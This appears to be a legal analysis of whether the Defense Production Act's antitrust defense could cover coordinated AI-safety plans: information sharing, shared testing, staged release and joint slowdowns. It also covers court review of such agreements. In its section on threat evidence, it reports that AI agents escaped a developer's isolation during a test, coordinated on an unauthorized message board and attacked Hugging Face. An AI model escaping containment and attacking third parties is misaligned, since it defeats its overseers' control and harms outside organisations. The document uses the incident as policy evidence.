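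The factual objection is weaker now that frontier models can attack realistic simulated networks without human help. The worry about vague standards still applies, including to an agreement among developers to pause until models were "safe". The objection to government compulsion has less force against a voluntary agreement, but customers who had to wait for a model would not have agreed to the delay.

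Before Trump rescinded it in 2025, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a useful precedent for applying the Act to AI. It supports agreements to share test results but offers little support for a slowdown, because its reporting duties did not stop companies from training or releasing their models.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon proposed to use the Act against a developer's safety limits. Anthropic's military contract prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, terms the Pentagon had originally accepted. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

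The threat probably concerned Title I, which lets the government put its orders first, make companies accept contracts, and allocate goods and services. According to Rozenshtein, the legal position depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, the government could say it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service, and that Claude without them was a product it did not sell. Rozenshtein thought the wide wording of the allocation power slightly favored the government here. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, the result would look much more like a new product, and it is doubtful that the Act lets the government demand one.

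Biden's order had slightly weakened Anthropic's position by making it harder to argue that the Act did not apply to AI at all. The definition of national defense applies to the whole Act, so officials who want to compel developers under Title I can also rely on any interpretation that helps developers under Section 708.

A broad definition would add little to this risk in military cases. The Pentagon did not need one in the Anthropic dispute, because supplying a model to the armed forces is a core case of national defense on any reading. The production-only reading would not have protected Anthropic either, since it restricts agreements to withhold a product but still lets the government demand more of it. A broad definition would matter more outside the military. If protecting water systems from AI attacks is national defense, a President could try to force a developer to give security agencies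 a model without its usual restrictions, by arguing that the agencies need it to defend those systems.

A safety agreement could also give the government leverage over developers. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that the mere availability of a legal power is sometimes enough to make a company cooperate. Under a staged-release plan, officials might approve the agreement only if developers allowed "any lawful use" of their models, and a developer that needed the antitrust defense would find it harder to refuse. The participants could reduce this danger by writing their limits on military use into the agreement, although the administering official could later modify it.

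### What each plan contributes

**Information sharing** withholds nothing from customers, so it is compatible with both readings. Sharing reports of attacks can keep models available to the agencies and companies that depend on them, much as munitions makers may share data to keep their supply chains working. Under the production-only reading, participants should describe the plan as protecting a supply of reliable AI services. Reports about dangerous uses of a model that works as intended fit that description less easily, so the wider reading would better support sharing them.

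**Shared testing** delays a release only for as long as the tests take. Manufacturers test ammunition before they deliver it, and this doesn't reduce the supply of usable ammunition. The same argument works for an AI model that might fail or act against its user. It works less well for a model that follows instructions reliably but could help a terrorist make a pathogen, because the customer wouldn't consider that model defective. Testing for that risk contributes to national defense by preventing harm, so the argument for covering it depends on the wider reading of "national defense".

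The staged-release plan would give a model to government agencies and infrastructure defenders first and delay its release to the public. Early supply resembles the priority that the Act has always allowed for defense orders. The delay is harder to defend as a diversion of resources because many customers can use the same model at once, whereas copper is used up. If a developer lacked the computing power to serve everyone, reserving it for defenders would be a diversion in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, the participants would have to argue that defenders need a head start over attackers, which is a good argument only on the wider reading.

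The joint-slowdown plan almost certainly fails if only production counts. On the wider reading, the operative words do not exclude it, but its sponsors would have to show that not having a more capable model helps to provide for national defense. The plan would also be contrary to the policy in Executive Order 13603, in which President Obama stated that the country needs an industrial and technological base that contributes to "the technological superiority of its national defense equipment". A President could amend that order, but until then officials would find it awkward to approve a general limit on progress.

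The plan would be stronger if it redirected resources as well as limiting training. Participants could promise to put the computing power they saved toward repairing hospital and utility software or testing models for the armed forces, and to end the cap when that work was done. The agreement would then resemble Truman's diversion of steel from cars to tanks. But developers who want a slowdown mainly because they cannot yet control the next generation of models may need it to last longer than any such project. They would then have to justify the extra time entirely by the benefit of not building the models.

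## The findings the government must make

Even if a safety plan would help provide for the national defense, Section 708 does not protect it until officials formally decide that it qualifies. Congress split that decision into three parts and gave each to a different person.

| Decision | Who makes it | When | Key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat finding | The President | Before officials consult companies about an agreement | Conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" |
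| Necessity certification | The official who will administer the agreement | Once there is a draft, before it takes effect | The agreement is "necessary to carry out the purposes of subsection (c)(1)", meaning to help provide for the national defense |
| Alternatives finding | The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman | Before the agreement takes effect | The purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through an agreement "having less anticompetitive effects or without any voluntary agreement" |

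The U.S. Congress apparently let the President delegate the threat finding, since he can delegate his authority under the paragraph that contains it. Elsewhere in Section 708, Congress required the President to make a determination "on a nondelegable basis", so it could have reserved the threat finding for him in the same way. In June 2026 Trump still made the munitions finding himself and delegated only the later steps. Doing the same for an AI agreement would be safer, because opponents could not argue that the finding was improperly delegated.

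The sponsoring official and the Attorney General must make their decisions in writing, both initially and at each five-year renewal. Congress did not require a new threat finding at renewal.

After an event that destroys or degrades critical infrastructure, the President can waive the early consultation with the antitrust authorities, but not the certification or the alternatives finding. Even after an AI attack on the power grid, the Attorney General would have to consider whether a less anticompetitive agreement would be enough.

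### How much "may" softens "direct"

"May" lowers the probability of harm that a President has to establish. "Direct" is a separate requirement about how the conditions would lead to the harm. A crack in a dam may pose a direct threat to the town below even if the dam will probably hold. A shortage of engineering students might weaken many dams in thirty years, but it is not a direct threat to the town, even if the shortage is certain.

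A President could therefore act on a modest chance that criminals will use a new model to disable a water system. It would be harder to act on a threat that develops through several stages. For example, competition might make developers hurry and test less, and a badly tested model might eventually cause an accident. This is close to the usual argument for a joint slowdown. A careful drafter would base the finding on what badly tested models can do and mention competition only as background.

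The conditions must also already "exist". A forecast about unbuilt models is not enough by itself, although present facts can support a fear about the future. In the munitions determination in the Federal Register, Trump listed existing problems, such as fragile supply chains, and found that they "may impair" American production. He gave no figures and explained the threat in one sentence. That suggests a low threshold in practice, but munitions are an easy case because a bottleneck in a missile factory is already inside a military production program, so the directness of the threat needs no explanation.

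The Act's definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure *protection*, so a finding about AI must strictly identify a threat to that protection, not just to the infrastructure. This usually makes no difference, because attackers who move faster than defenders defeat the protection as well. A President could follow the munitions wording and find that new models may impair operators' ability to protect vital systems.

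A low threshold makes sense at this stage because the threat finding only allows officials to start talking to companies. It does not depend on what the companies later agree to do, so the same finding could come before an exchange of security reports or a two-year pause.

### The evidence for a threat finding

A President would probably begin with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, since it harmed an outside company and no person ordered it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls it the first confirmed case of a leading developer losing control of its own model in a formal test. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behavior), slowed its other development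 and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the attack as the most notable in a recent wave of autonomous breaches.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that a developer's attempt to isolate a model can fail and that the model may then attack third parties. It does not by itself establish a threat to national defense, because Hugging Face is not a vital network like a power grid. In tests, however, the newest models have also taken over simulated company networks. Together, the attack and the tests reasonably support a finding that an AI system might break into a vital network, with or without a person directing it.

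Amodei's warning is less useful. He said AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months, according to The Indian Express. This is a forecast about future systems from an executive who was asking for a waiver at the time.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 is better evidence because it records what the government itself thought. The order created the voluntary process for submitting models early and gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the cyber defenses of government systems. It also told the Defense Department, CISA and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the AI industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The 30-day deadline suggests that the administration did not consider the problem remote.

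### Official statements that point the other way

In the same order, Trump explicitly ruled out mandatory approval of models. On September 29 he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which large technology companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. They also promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to follow up on the audits. Trump praised this as "tremendous self-policing". By late November the administration still largely favored voluntary safeguards, according to Tam in *United States*.

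Other officials have praised the competition that a slowdown would restrain. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, said in March, "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs". Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that he also welcomed their models overtaking one another on some benchmark every week.

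None of these statements denies that there is a threat. Under the Accord, companies are supposed to make sure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which suggests that someone thought this could happen. The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI, and the FTC is investigating several developers. A President could therefore make the threat finding without contradicting himself much. The statements are a bigger problem for the necessity certification, because an official who says that self-policing works cannot easily certify that an agreement is necessary.

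### What "necessary" requires

On a strict reading, an agreement is necessary only if nothing else would achieve the purpose, while a looser reading requires only that it make a real contribution. The Supreme Court read the same word loosely in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), holding that Congress's power to pass "necessary and proper" laws includes laws that are merely useful. The looser reading also fits Section 708 better, because the Attorney General separately decides whether the government could manage without an agreement. If "necessary" meant indispensable, the two decisions would largely repeat each other.

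Even the looser reading requires the official to explain what the agreement would add. The Accord makes this harder, since companies have already promised on paper to do some of the same things. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". But a Section 708 agreement is voluntary too, so its sponsor could not claim it would force anyone to participate. The agreement would mainly add government supervision and an antitrust defense. Companies that meet under the Accord probably have neither, since the administration does not seem to have made it under Section 708.

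The choice of sponsor affects how convincing the certification is. The Secretary of Homeland Security is the natural choice for a plan to protect infrastructure, and the Department of Homeland Security also administers the overall Section 708 process. The Secretary of Commerce might suit shared testing better, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Either secretary would have to state a national defense purpose and explain how the participants' promises serve it. Making AI safer would not be sufficient grounds by itself.

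### Less restrictive options under existing law

The Attorney General must compare the agreement with agreements that restrict competition less and with having no agreement. The word "reasonably" gives some room, because an option that would take years or leave out the most important developer is not a reasonable substitute. According to the primer on Mondaq, there are no reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement, probably because sponsors and antitrust officials work out the structure before anyone asks for approval. For AI developers, the comparison would probably lead to a narrower plan rather than a refusal.

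OpenAI slowed its own work after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Neither needed an antitrust defense, because each acted alone. Acting alone works well when one company is clearly ahead, but if several are close together, a rival's release can end the benefit of one company's delay. Baasch argued that the government should stay out because models overtake one another every week, but that pace is also evidence that a single company's restraint may not achieve much.

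Developers could use the milder antitrust treatment in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to build common safety tests. If they notified the government in time, plaintiffs could recover only their actual losses. But the Act excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research or how they market or distribute their own products. A common testing laboratory could qualify, but a 60-day delay or a cap on training very probably would not.

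Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, a company can describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions. Judges may find the reasoning in a favorable letter persuasive, but the letter does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

The 2014 cybersecurity policy statement and the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act cover much of the information-sharing plan. In the statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information, such as signs of an attack or methods of defense. The agencies contrasted this with information about prices, output or business plans, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. The 2015 law went further by giving companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging cyber threat information for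 security purposes. That exemption also binds private plaintiffs. But the law's information-sharing authorities last only until December 11, 2026, so this alternative could expire at the same time as the Defense Production Act's definitions.

Some of the best alternatives involve no agreement among developers. The vulnerability clearinghouse could pass warnings from one company to another. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed with CAISI to submit new models for review before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary critical of joint safety work, credits CAISI's predecessor within the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute, with more than 40 evaluations.

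The Attorney General might also have to consider the compulsory powers in Title I of the Act, which officials can use "without any voluntary agreement". The government could order a developer to serve agencies first, and Section 707 would protect the developer from damages for complying. But Title I does not let the President control general distribution in the civilian market unless the material is scarce, and it is hard to call a model scarce when it can serve millions of users at once. The compulsory powers could therefore give defenders early access without delaying public release.

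| Plan | Main alternatives | What they would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing plan | The 2014 statement, the 2015 law and the clearinghouse | Reports about biological misuse or loss of control with no cyber threat |
| Shared-testing plan | Separate agreements with CAISI, or a joint testing venture | A promise by every developer to test before release |
| Staged-release plan | Separate delays, or early access without a public delay | Keeping comparable models from attackers while defenders make repairs |
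| Joint-slowdown plan | Separate pauses, outside audits and stricter isolation of test systems | A common limit on how fast developers proceed |

### What antitrust officials have said about an exemption

Current and former antitrust officials mostly think that existing law is enough. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, was head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in September 2026. He suggested that the existing framework could accommodate safety coordination. He also offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern but said nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360 reported that by October 7, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

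Woodward also said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to deal with AI. That would mainly help the information-sharing plan. His remarks are not a considered view on Section 708. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

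Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He thought legitimate safety collaboration needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it. His argument is persuasive for most exchanges of security information, but less so for a staged release, where a developer might want its rivals to wait even if its own product were perfectly secure.

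Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, argued that the government should enforce existing laws against unsafe products. She said that these laws could already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI companies had no exemption from them. An Attorney General could treat such enforcement as an alternative to an agreement, although it often comes after the harm and might be too slow to protect a utility.

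These opinions would not bind an Attorney General, and the officials who advise on the question may change. Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Antitrust Division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, whom the Attorney General must consult, has been openly suspicious of an exemption.

Competitors have had no general guidance on collaboration since December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026. In March, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he wanted "clear, stable guidance for the business community", according to Eichelberger's *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (2026). In April he told a conference that the division wanted America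 to be an AI "giant" but also wanted companies to follow the rules on information sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

They do not seem to have issued guidance on AI safety by mid-November, when a panel of antitrust experts was still discussing the need for it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the panel rejected a formal exemption but thought that guidance or prompt business review letters would help. One member suggested that a standards body could address safety under current law. Another warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards and justified them as safety measures.

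### The dilemma

The closer a plan is to ordinary lawful cooperation, the harder it is to show that it needs a Section 708 agreement. Developers can already warn one another about attacks under the 2014 statement and the 2015 law, so an Attorney General might conclude that they don't need an agreement to do so. A joint slowdown clearly needs an antitrust defense, but it also has the most obvious milder alternatives.

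Some plans could still be approved. Congress created an antitrust defense because it expected some useful agreements to violate antitrust law without one. The Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve an agreement's purpose, but need not find that the agreement has little effect on competition. A plan that restricts output could pass if its sponsors could justify how long the restriction lasts and which models it covers. The staged-release plan is the most promising, because it needs the antitrust defense and its purpose is specific enough for the Attorney General to judge whether a less harmful alternative would achieve it.

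### Whether legal uncertainty makes an agreement necessary

The dilemma assumes that developers know what the law permits. If they do not, they may avoid cooperation that a court would have approved, and the government's purpose would go unmet. An Attorney General could then find that the purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" without an agreement.

There is already some evidence for this. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow AI development. They cited Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it. The plaintiffs accept that AI may carry safety risks but argue that the alleged agreement illegally restricts competition. They still have to prove the agreement existed, but a lawyer could cite their suit when advising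 a developer to say less to its rivals.

Courts have also disagreed about when companies that share data have made an agreement. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels fixed room rates through shared software that used their confidential data. In 2025 another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, although the allegations differed. Developers that sent confidential incident reports to a shared database would not be setting prices, but their lawyers might worry if the reports also revealed when new models were due.

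Still, uncertainty is a weaker reason for some plans than for others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held safety talks without a waiver, so uncertainty had not stopped all cooperation. Section 708 offers an untested defense and would not prevent a lawsuit. For information sharing, new guidance might reassure companies almost as much with much less procedure.

Guidance would be less useful for a plan that restricts output. One member of the Chamber's panel doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against harm to competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar public-safety defense. The panelist concluded that agencies should issue guidance and Congress should stay out. But if the argument is right, agencies cannot make a restrictive safety plan lawful by explaining existing law, and only a statutory defense would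 protect it.

Developers could strengthen their claim by first asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. If the Department cleared the plan, they might not need Section 708. If it refused, that would be good evidence that the alternatives under ordinary law were inadequate. The Attorney General should be more skeptical of developers who cited legal uncertainty but had never submitted a specific plan for review.

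### Draft findings for a staged-release plan

The sample staged-release plan delays every new model for 60 days, which is too broad for these findings. A version with a better chance would cover only models that the government considers capable of seriously damaging vital systems, and would let the administering official end the delay early. The three decisions for that version might read as follows.

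The President would find:

> Conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defense, particularly to critical infrastructure protection. The newest AI models can break into realistic test networks without human help. In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company's systems without authorization. Many operators of water, power and hospital systems are slow to fix newly discovered weaknesses. The public release of more capable models may therefore impair the operators' ability to protect systems vital to the United States.

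The Secretary of Homeland Security would certify:

> I approve this agreement and certify that it is necessary to help provide for the national defense. It applies only to models that the government has found capable of seriously damaging the systems listed in the annex. For up to 60 days, participants will offer such a model only to government agencies and to the operators and suppliers of those systems. The operators and suppliers need this time to repair weaknesses. One developer's delay will not protect them if another developer releases a comparable model. I will end the delay early if the operators and suppliers finish the repairs.

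The Attorney General would find:

> After consulting the Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, I find that this purpose may not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. Sharing information about weaknesses would help operators, but neither that nor early access without a public delay would keep comparable models from attackers. Developers have delayed models separately, but on [number] occasions a comparable model reached the public before operators had made their repairs. A 30-day delay would be too short for [percentage] of operators. Each participant remains free to set its own prices and decide which models to train. Participants may share release dates only with the administering official.

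The President's finding is the easiest to support because each of its sentences describes a present condition and the last connects those conditions to infrastructure protection. The Secretary's certification depends on the annex. A list of specific systems would show which operators should receive early access and make it harder for developers to reserve their models for their best customers.

The main weakness of the Attorney General's finding is its blanks. Officials would need data on how quickly comparable models follow one another and how long utilities take to install repairs. They would also have to explain why the June executive order, which already gives the government and chosen partners up to 30 days of early access, is not enough. If most utilities could make the important repairs in 30 days, the Attorney General should refuse a 60-day delay. If they needed six months, a 60-day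 delay might restrain competition without achieving its purpose.

The answer could also vary from model to model. If one developer were several months ahead of the others, its own decision to wait would protect defenders about as well as a joint promise. The agreement could therefore apply only when a second participant had a comparable model or expected to have one within 60 days. Participants would report this information confidentially to the official, because rivals should not learn about each other's progress.

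### Which findings fail for a joint slowdown

| Decision | Narrower staged-release plan | Joint-slowdown plan |
|---|---|---|
| Threat finding | Likely to hold | Likely to hold on the same evidence |
| Necessity certification | Good if the sponsor names the systems at risk | Doubtful |
| Alternatives finding | Plausible with data on repairs and releases | Fails on the present evidence |

The President could use the same threat finding for a joint slowdown, because the finding describes the danger rather than the plan. The certification is much harder. The sample slowdown caps all large training runs until evaluators certify general safety conditions, so the Secretary would have to explain how limiting harmless models helps protect infrastructure. He would also be certifying a joint limit on development under an administration that has repeatedly praised competition and self-policing.

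A general cap fails the alternatives finding because several obvious alternatives would restrain competition less. Participants could limit the release of dangerous models without limiting training. They could pause only models that fail a particular test, or let each developer contract separately with an auditor. The narrower staged-release plan is also a milder agreement that serves much of the same purpose. An Attorney General would have to reject all of these before approving a general cap.

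The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for going beyond controls on release. Most of the agents ran an internal research model, so delaying its public release would not have prevented the attack. If the main danger arises while developers are still training and testing a model, controls on release come too late. But the attack is also an argument for a less restrictive remedy, better isolation of test systems. OpenAI paused some of its own training afterward, which is further evidence that a company can respond to an incident without an agreement.

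The finding might be possible for a much narrower pause. Suppose government tests showed that no participant could reliably contain models trained by a particular method, and that attempts to improve isolation had failed. The Attorney General could then reasonably approve a joint pause in that kind of training until a participant demonstrated a safe way to continue.

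## How courts would review a broad reading

An agreement under Section 708 can take effect without a judge's approval, so courts probably wouldn't consider whether AI safety counts as national defense until somebody sued the developers for violating antitrust law.

### How a case would begin

If the developers adopt the staged-release plan, a software company that has to wait 60 days for a model it wants to build on could sue the participants for damages. A state attorney general could bring a similar claim on behalf of the state's consumers. A rival developer outside the agreement would have more trouble suing over the delay, because it normally gains customers when its competitors hold a product back. It would have a better claim if the participants had denied it something it needed, such as shared warnings about attacks.

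Antitrust plaintiffs often struggle to prove that competitors had an agreement. A plaintiff challenging a Section 708 agreement could probably read it, because Section 708 makes it open to public inspection, except for sensitive material. The developers would admit the agreement and plead Section 708 as a defense.

| Issue | Who must prove it |
|---|---|
| Competitors made an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade | The plaintiff |
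| The President initiated the agreement, and officials approved it in accordance with Section 708 | The developers |
| The President or a designee authorized the agreement and actively supervised it | The developers |
| The developers followed Section 708, its regulations and the agreement's terms | The developers |
| The developers acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws | The plaintiff |

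If the defense failed, ordinary antitrust law would decide the case, and a plaintiff suing over a joint slowdown might have to prove little besides damages. The 2026 law-firm primer on Mondaq found no published decision on the defense and called its outer boundaries "somewhat ambiguous".

Courts would review the parts of the legal defense differently. They decide for themselves what a statute means, but they defer heavily to a President's judgment that a threat exists. Whether the developers stayed within their agreement is mostly a question of fact.

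### Whether a judge can look behind the approval

The developers would first argue that the Secretary and the Attorney General settled the meaning of "national defense" when they approved the agreement, and that a company cannot reasonably be expected to know the Act better than they do.

The Act's text supports judicial review of whether an agreement falls within its scope. Section 708's antitrust defense covers only agreements that officials approved "in accordance with this section", and the section authorizes only agreements that help provide for the national defense. The government's compilation of the Act also prints a companion provision beside Section 708, in which Congress denied immunity for acts "outside the scope and purpose" of the Act. To apply those words, a judge must decide what the Act's scope is.

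In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a clinic sued a company for damages under a federal law restricting unsolicited faxes, and the company relied on a federal agency's interpretation of that law. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge was not bound by the agency's interpretation and had to decide what the law meant. Developers who relied on the Attorney General's interpretation of "national defense" would face a similar risk that a court would read the term differently.

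### What "national defense" means after *Loper Bright*

For forty years, courts accepted a federal agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, under a rule called *Chevron* deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must use their own judgment to find the best reading. That case concerned the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies, which would not govern an antitrust suit between private parties. But judges in private suits already interpreted statutes for themselves, so the developers could not expect more deference there.

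Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an official discretion within limits, and it did so elsewhere in the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the President give priority to contracts that "he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the Act defines critical technology partly by what the President designates. The definition of national defense has no such words. A judge would probably conclude that Congress gave the President discretion over how to promote national defense but not over what the term means.

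Under *Loper Bright*, the government's view would still carry some weight, depending on how thorough and consistent its reasoning is. Courts have given particular respect to interpretations made around the time the statute was enacted. The government has no long practice of treating AI safety as national defense, since Trump rescinded Biden's AI reporting order.

Courts would give officials' views more weight on facts within their expertise. If the Department of Homeland Security explained how long utilities need to repair their systems, a judge should take that seriously. The department's opinion on whether a delay counts as "protection" would get less weight, because that depends on what the word means.

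### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to read vague statutory language as granting a power of vast economic or political significance. The most recent major case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" imports. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

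Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, noted that no President had used the law for tariffs in half a century, and that the government claimed the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion. He rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes and, at least for tariffs, one for foreign affairs. Justice Kagan and two others thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that the Court has not settled what counts as "vast" significance, or whether the doctrine requires a clear statement from Congress or is only one tool among several.

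Opponents of a joint slowdown would find much of Roberts's opinion useful. No President appears to have used Section 708 to hold back a whole technology, and a cap on the most capable AI models could affect most of the economy. The developers could answer that the tariff case was about a President taxing people without their consent, whereas a voluntary agreement compels nobody to join. This is a good answer, but the slowdown would also affect customers, who would lose their antitrust claims without having agreed to anything.

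The developers also have a better statute than the government had in the tariff case. Congress explicitly created the antitrust defense in Section 708, and it required written findings, public notices and a five-year limit. These restrictions make Section 708 look more like the tariff laws that Roberts contrasted with the unlimited power the President claimed. In those laws, Congress had set caps and required investigations.

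Rozenshtein makes a related argument about the Pentagon's threat to use Title I against Anthropic. He writes that Congress clearly authorized some direction of the economy, but that demands become harder to defend under the doctrine as they move away from priority access to existing products. Agreements under Section 708 also vary in how close they are to what Congress plainly authorized. An agreement among munitions makers to share data to increase production is close, while an agreement among AI developers to stop training is far from it.

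A plaintiff might not need the major questions doctrine. All six justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's majority joined the part of the opinion that used ordinary interpretation. They reasoned that a general power to "regulate" does not include a distinct power that Congress normally grants expressly. Opponents could make the same argument about limits on output, because the original Defense Production Act had separate provisions for rationing and credit control. That argument resembles the production-only reading, and the developers could cite in response the 2009 amendment that removed production from Section 708.

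### How narrowly courts read antitrust exemptions

Courts read exemptions from the antitrust laws narrowly. In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), an insurer had agreed with pharmacies on what they would charge its policyholders for drugs. Federal law exempted "the business of insurance" from much of antitrust law, but the Supreme Court held that the agreements were not the business of insurance, even though they helped the insurer control its costs. A judge could similarly decide that a safety agreement benefits infrastructure but does not count as infrastructure protection.

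Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and Congress wrote a similar rule into the opening words of Section 708, which bar any antitrust defense except the one in subsection (j). If "help provide for the national defense" can reasonably have two meanings, a court is therefore more likely to choose the one that protects less conduct. A judge still cannot ignore clear words, so a narrow reading cannot remove critical infrastructure protection from the definition.

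A judge who wanted to limit the antitrust defense would also have to decide which words to read narrowly. "National defense" has the same definition throughout the Act, so a narrow reading adopted in an antitrust case could also restrict loans and priority orders for the same subjects. Reading "help provide for" strictly would avoid that effect, because the phrase affects only voluntary agreements.

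### Whether the President's threat finding was justified

The leading case on presidential discretion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Members of Congress and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, claiming that officials had violated required procedures before the President approved it. The Court held that the President is not an "agency" whose actions courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. It also held that when a statute leaves a decision to the President's discretion, courts cannot review how he uses that discretion.

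Courts could still review a threat finding to some extent under *Dalton v. Specter*. The base-closure statute in that case let the President approve or reject the closures for any reason, but Section 708 requires him to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The Court assumed, without deciding, that judges can hear some claims that a President violated a statutory command. In a separate opinion, Justice Blackmun understood the decision to leave room for challenges to a President who exceeds his statutory authority.

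Later cases suggest that courts hesitate to scrutinize a president's findings but decide for themselves what a statute's words mean. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on travel from several countries under a law that let the President exclude foreigners after finding that their entry would harm the national interest. The Court doubted that judges could closely examine such a finding. But in December 2025, when President Trump asked to deploy the National Guard in Illinois, the Court decided for itself what the statute probably meant by "regular forces" and refused his request at a preliminary stage.

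A judge would probably check whether the President had found a threat and whether that finding concerned something the Act calls national defense, but would be unlikely to weigh the evidence about what AI models can do. Some of the deference in *Trump v. Hawaii* came from the President's traditional role in foreign affairs, so a finding about the domestic software market might get slightly less deference.

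### Challenges to the other official decisions

The Secretary's certification and the Attorney General's finding are easier to challenge in court than the President's threat finding. In *Dalton*, the officials' reports were not final because they had no effect until the President acted. Under section 708, the President acts first, and the agreement takes effect only after the other two decisions. Opponents could therefore probably sue the government under the Administrative Procedure Act to set those decisions aside, without suing the developers. If the President delegated the threat finding, opponents might be able to challenge it the same way.

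The government would argue that Congress left these judgments entirely to the officials. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a law letting the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable gave courts no standard for reviewing his judgment. But Section 708 requires a written finding about less anticompetitive alternatives, which a judge can compare with the evidence.

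The government could also argue that Congress meant to bar other lawsuits, because the only ones Section 708 specifically mentions are over withheld records. Under subsection (m), the federal trial court in Washington can order the release of transcripts and other records, and it decides afresh whether officials properly withheld them. But courts generally presume that people can challenge an agency's final decisions, and a special rule for records is weak evidence that Congress meant to prevent such challenges. In practice, subsection (m) would help plaintiffs, since the transcripts would show whether the developers had talked about water systems or about one another's prices.

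A challenge could also come years after an agreement is approved. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the usual six-year period for suing an agency starts when its action injures the plaintiff. A software company founded in the agreement's third year could therefore contest the original approval.

### Whether the developers stayed within the agreement

Judges would defer little to developers about their own conduct. The antitrust defense applies "only if and to the extent" that a developer shows its action was within the agreement's scope, so it may protect only part of what the developer did. A developer that held back a model for 75 days under a 60-day agreement would have to defend the last 15 days under ordinary antitrust law.

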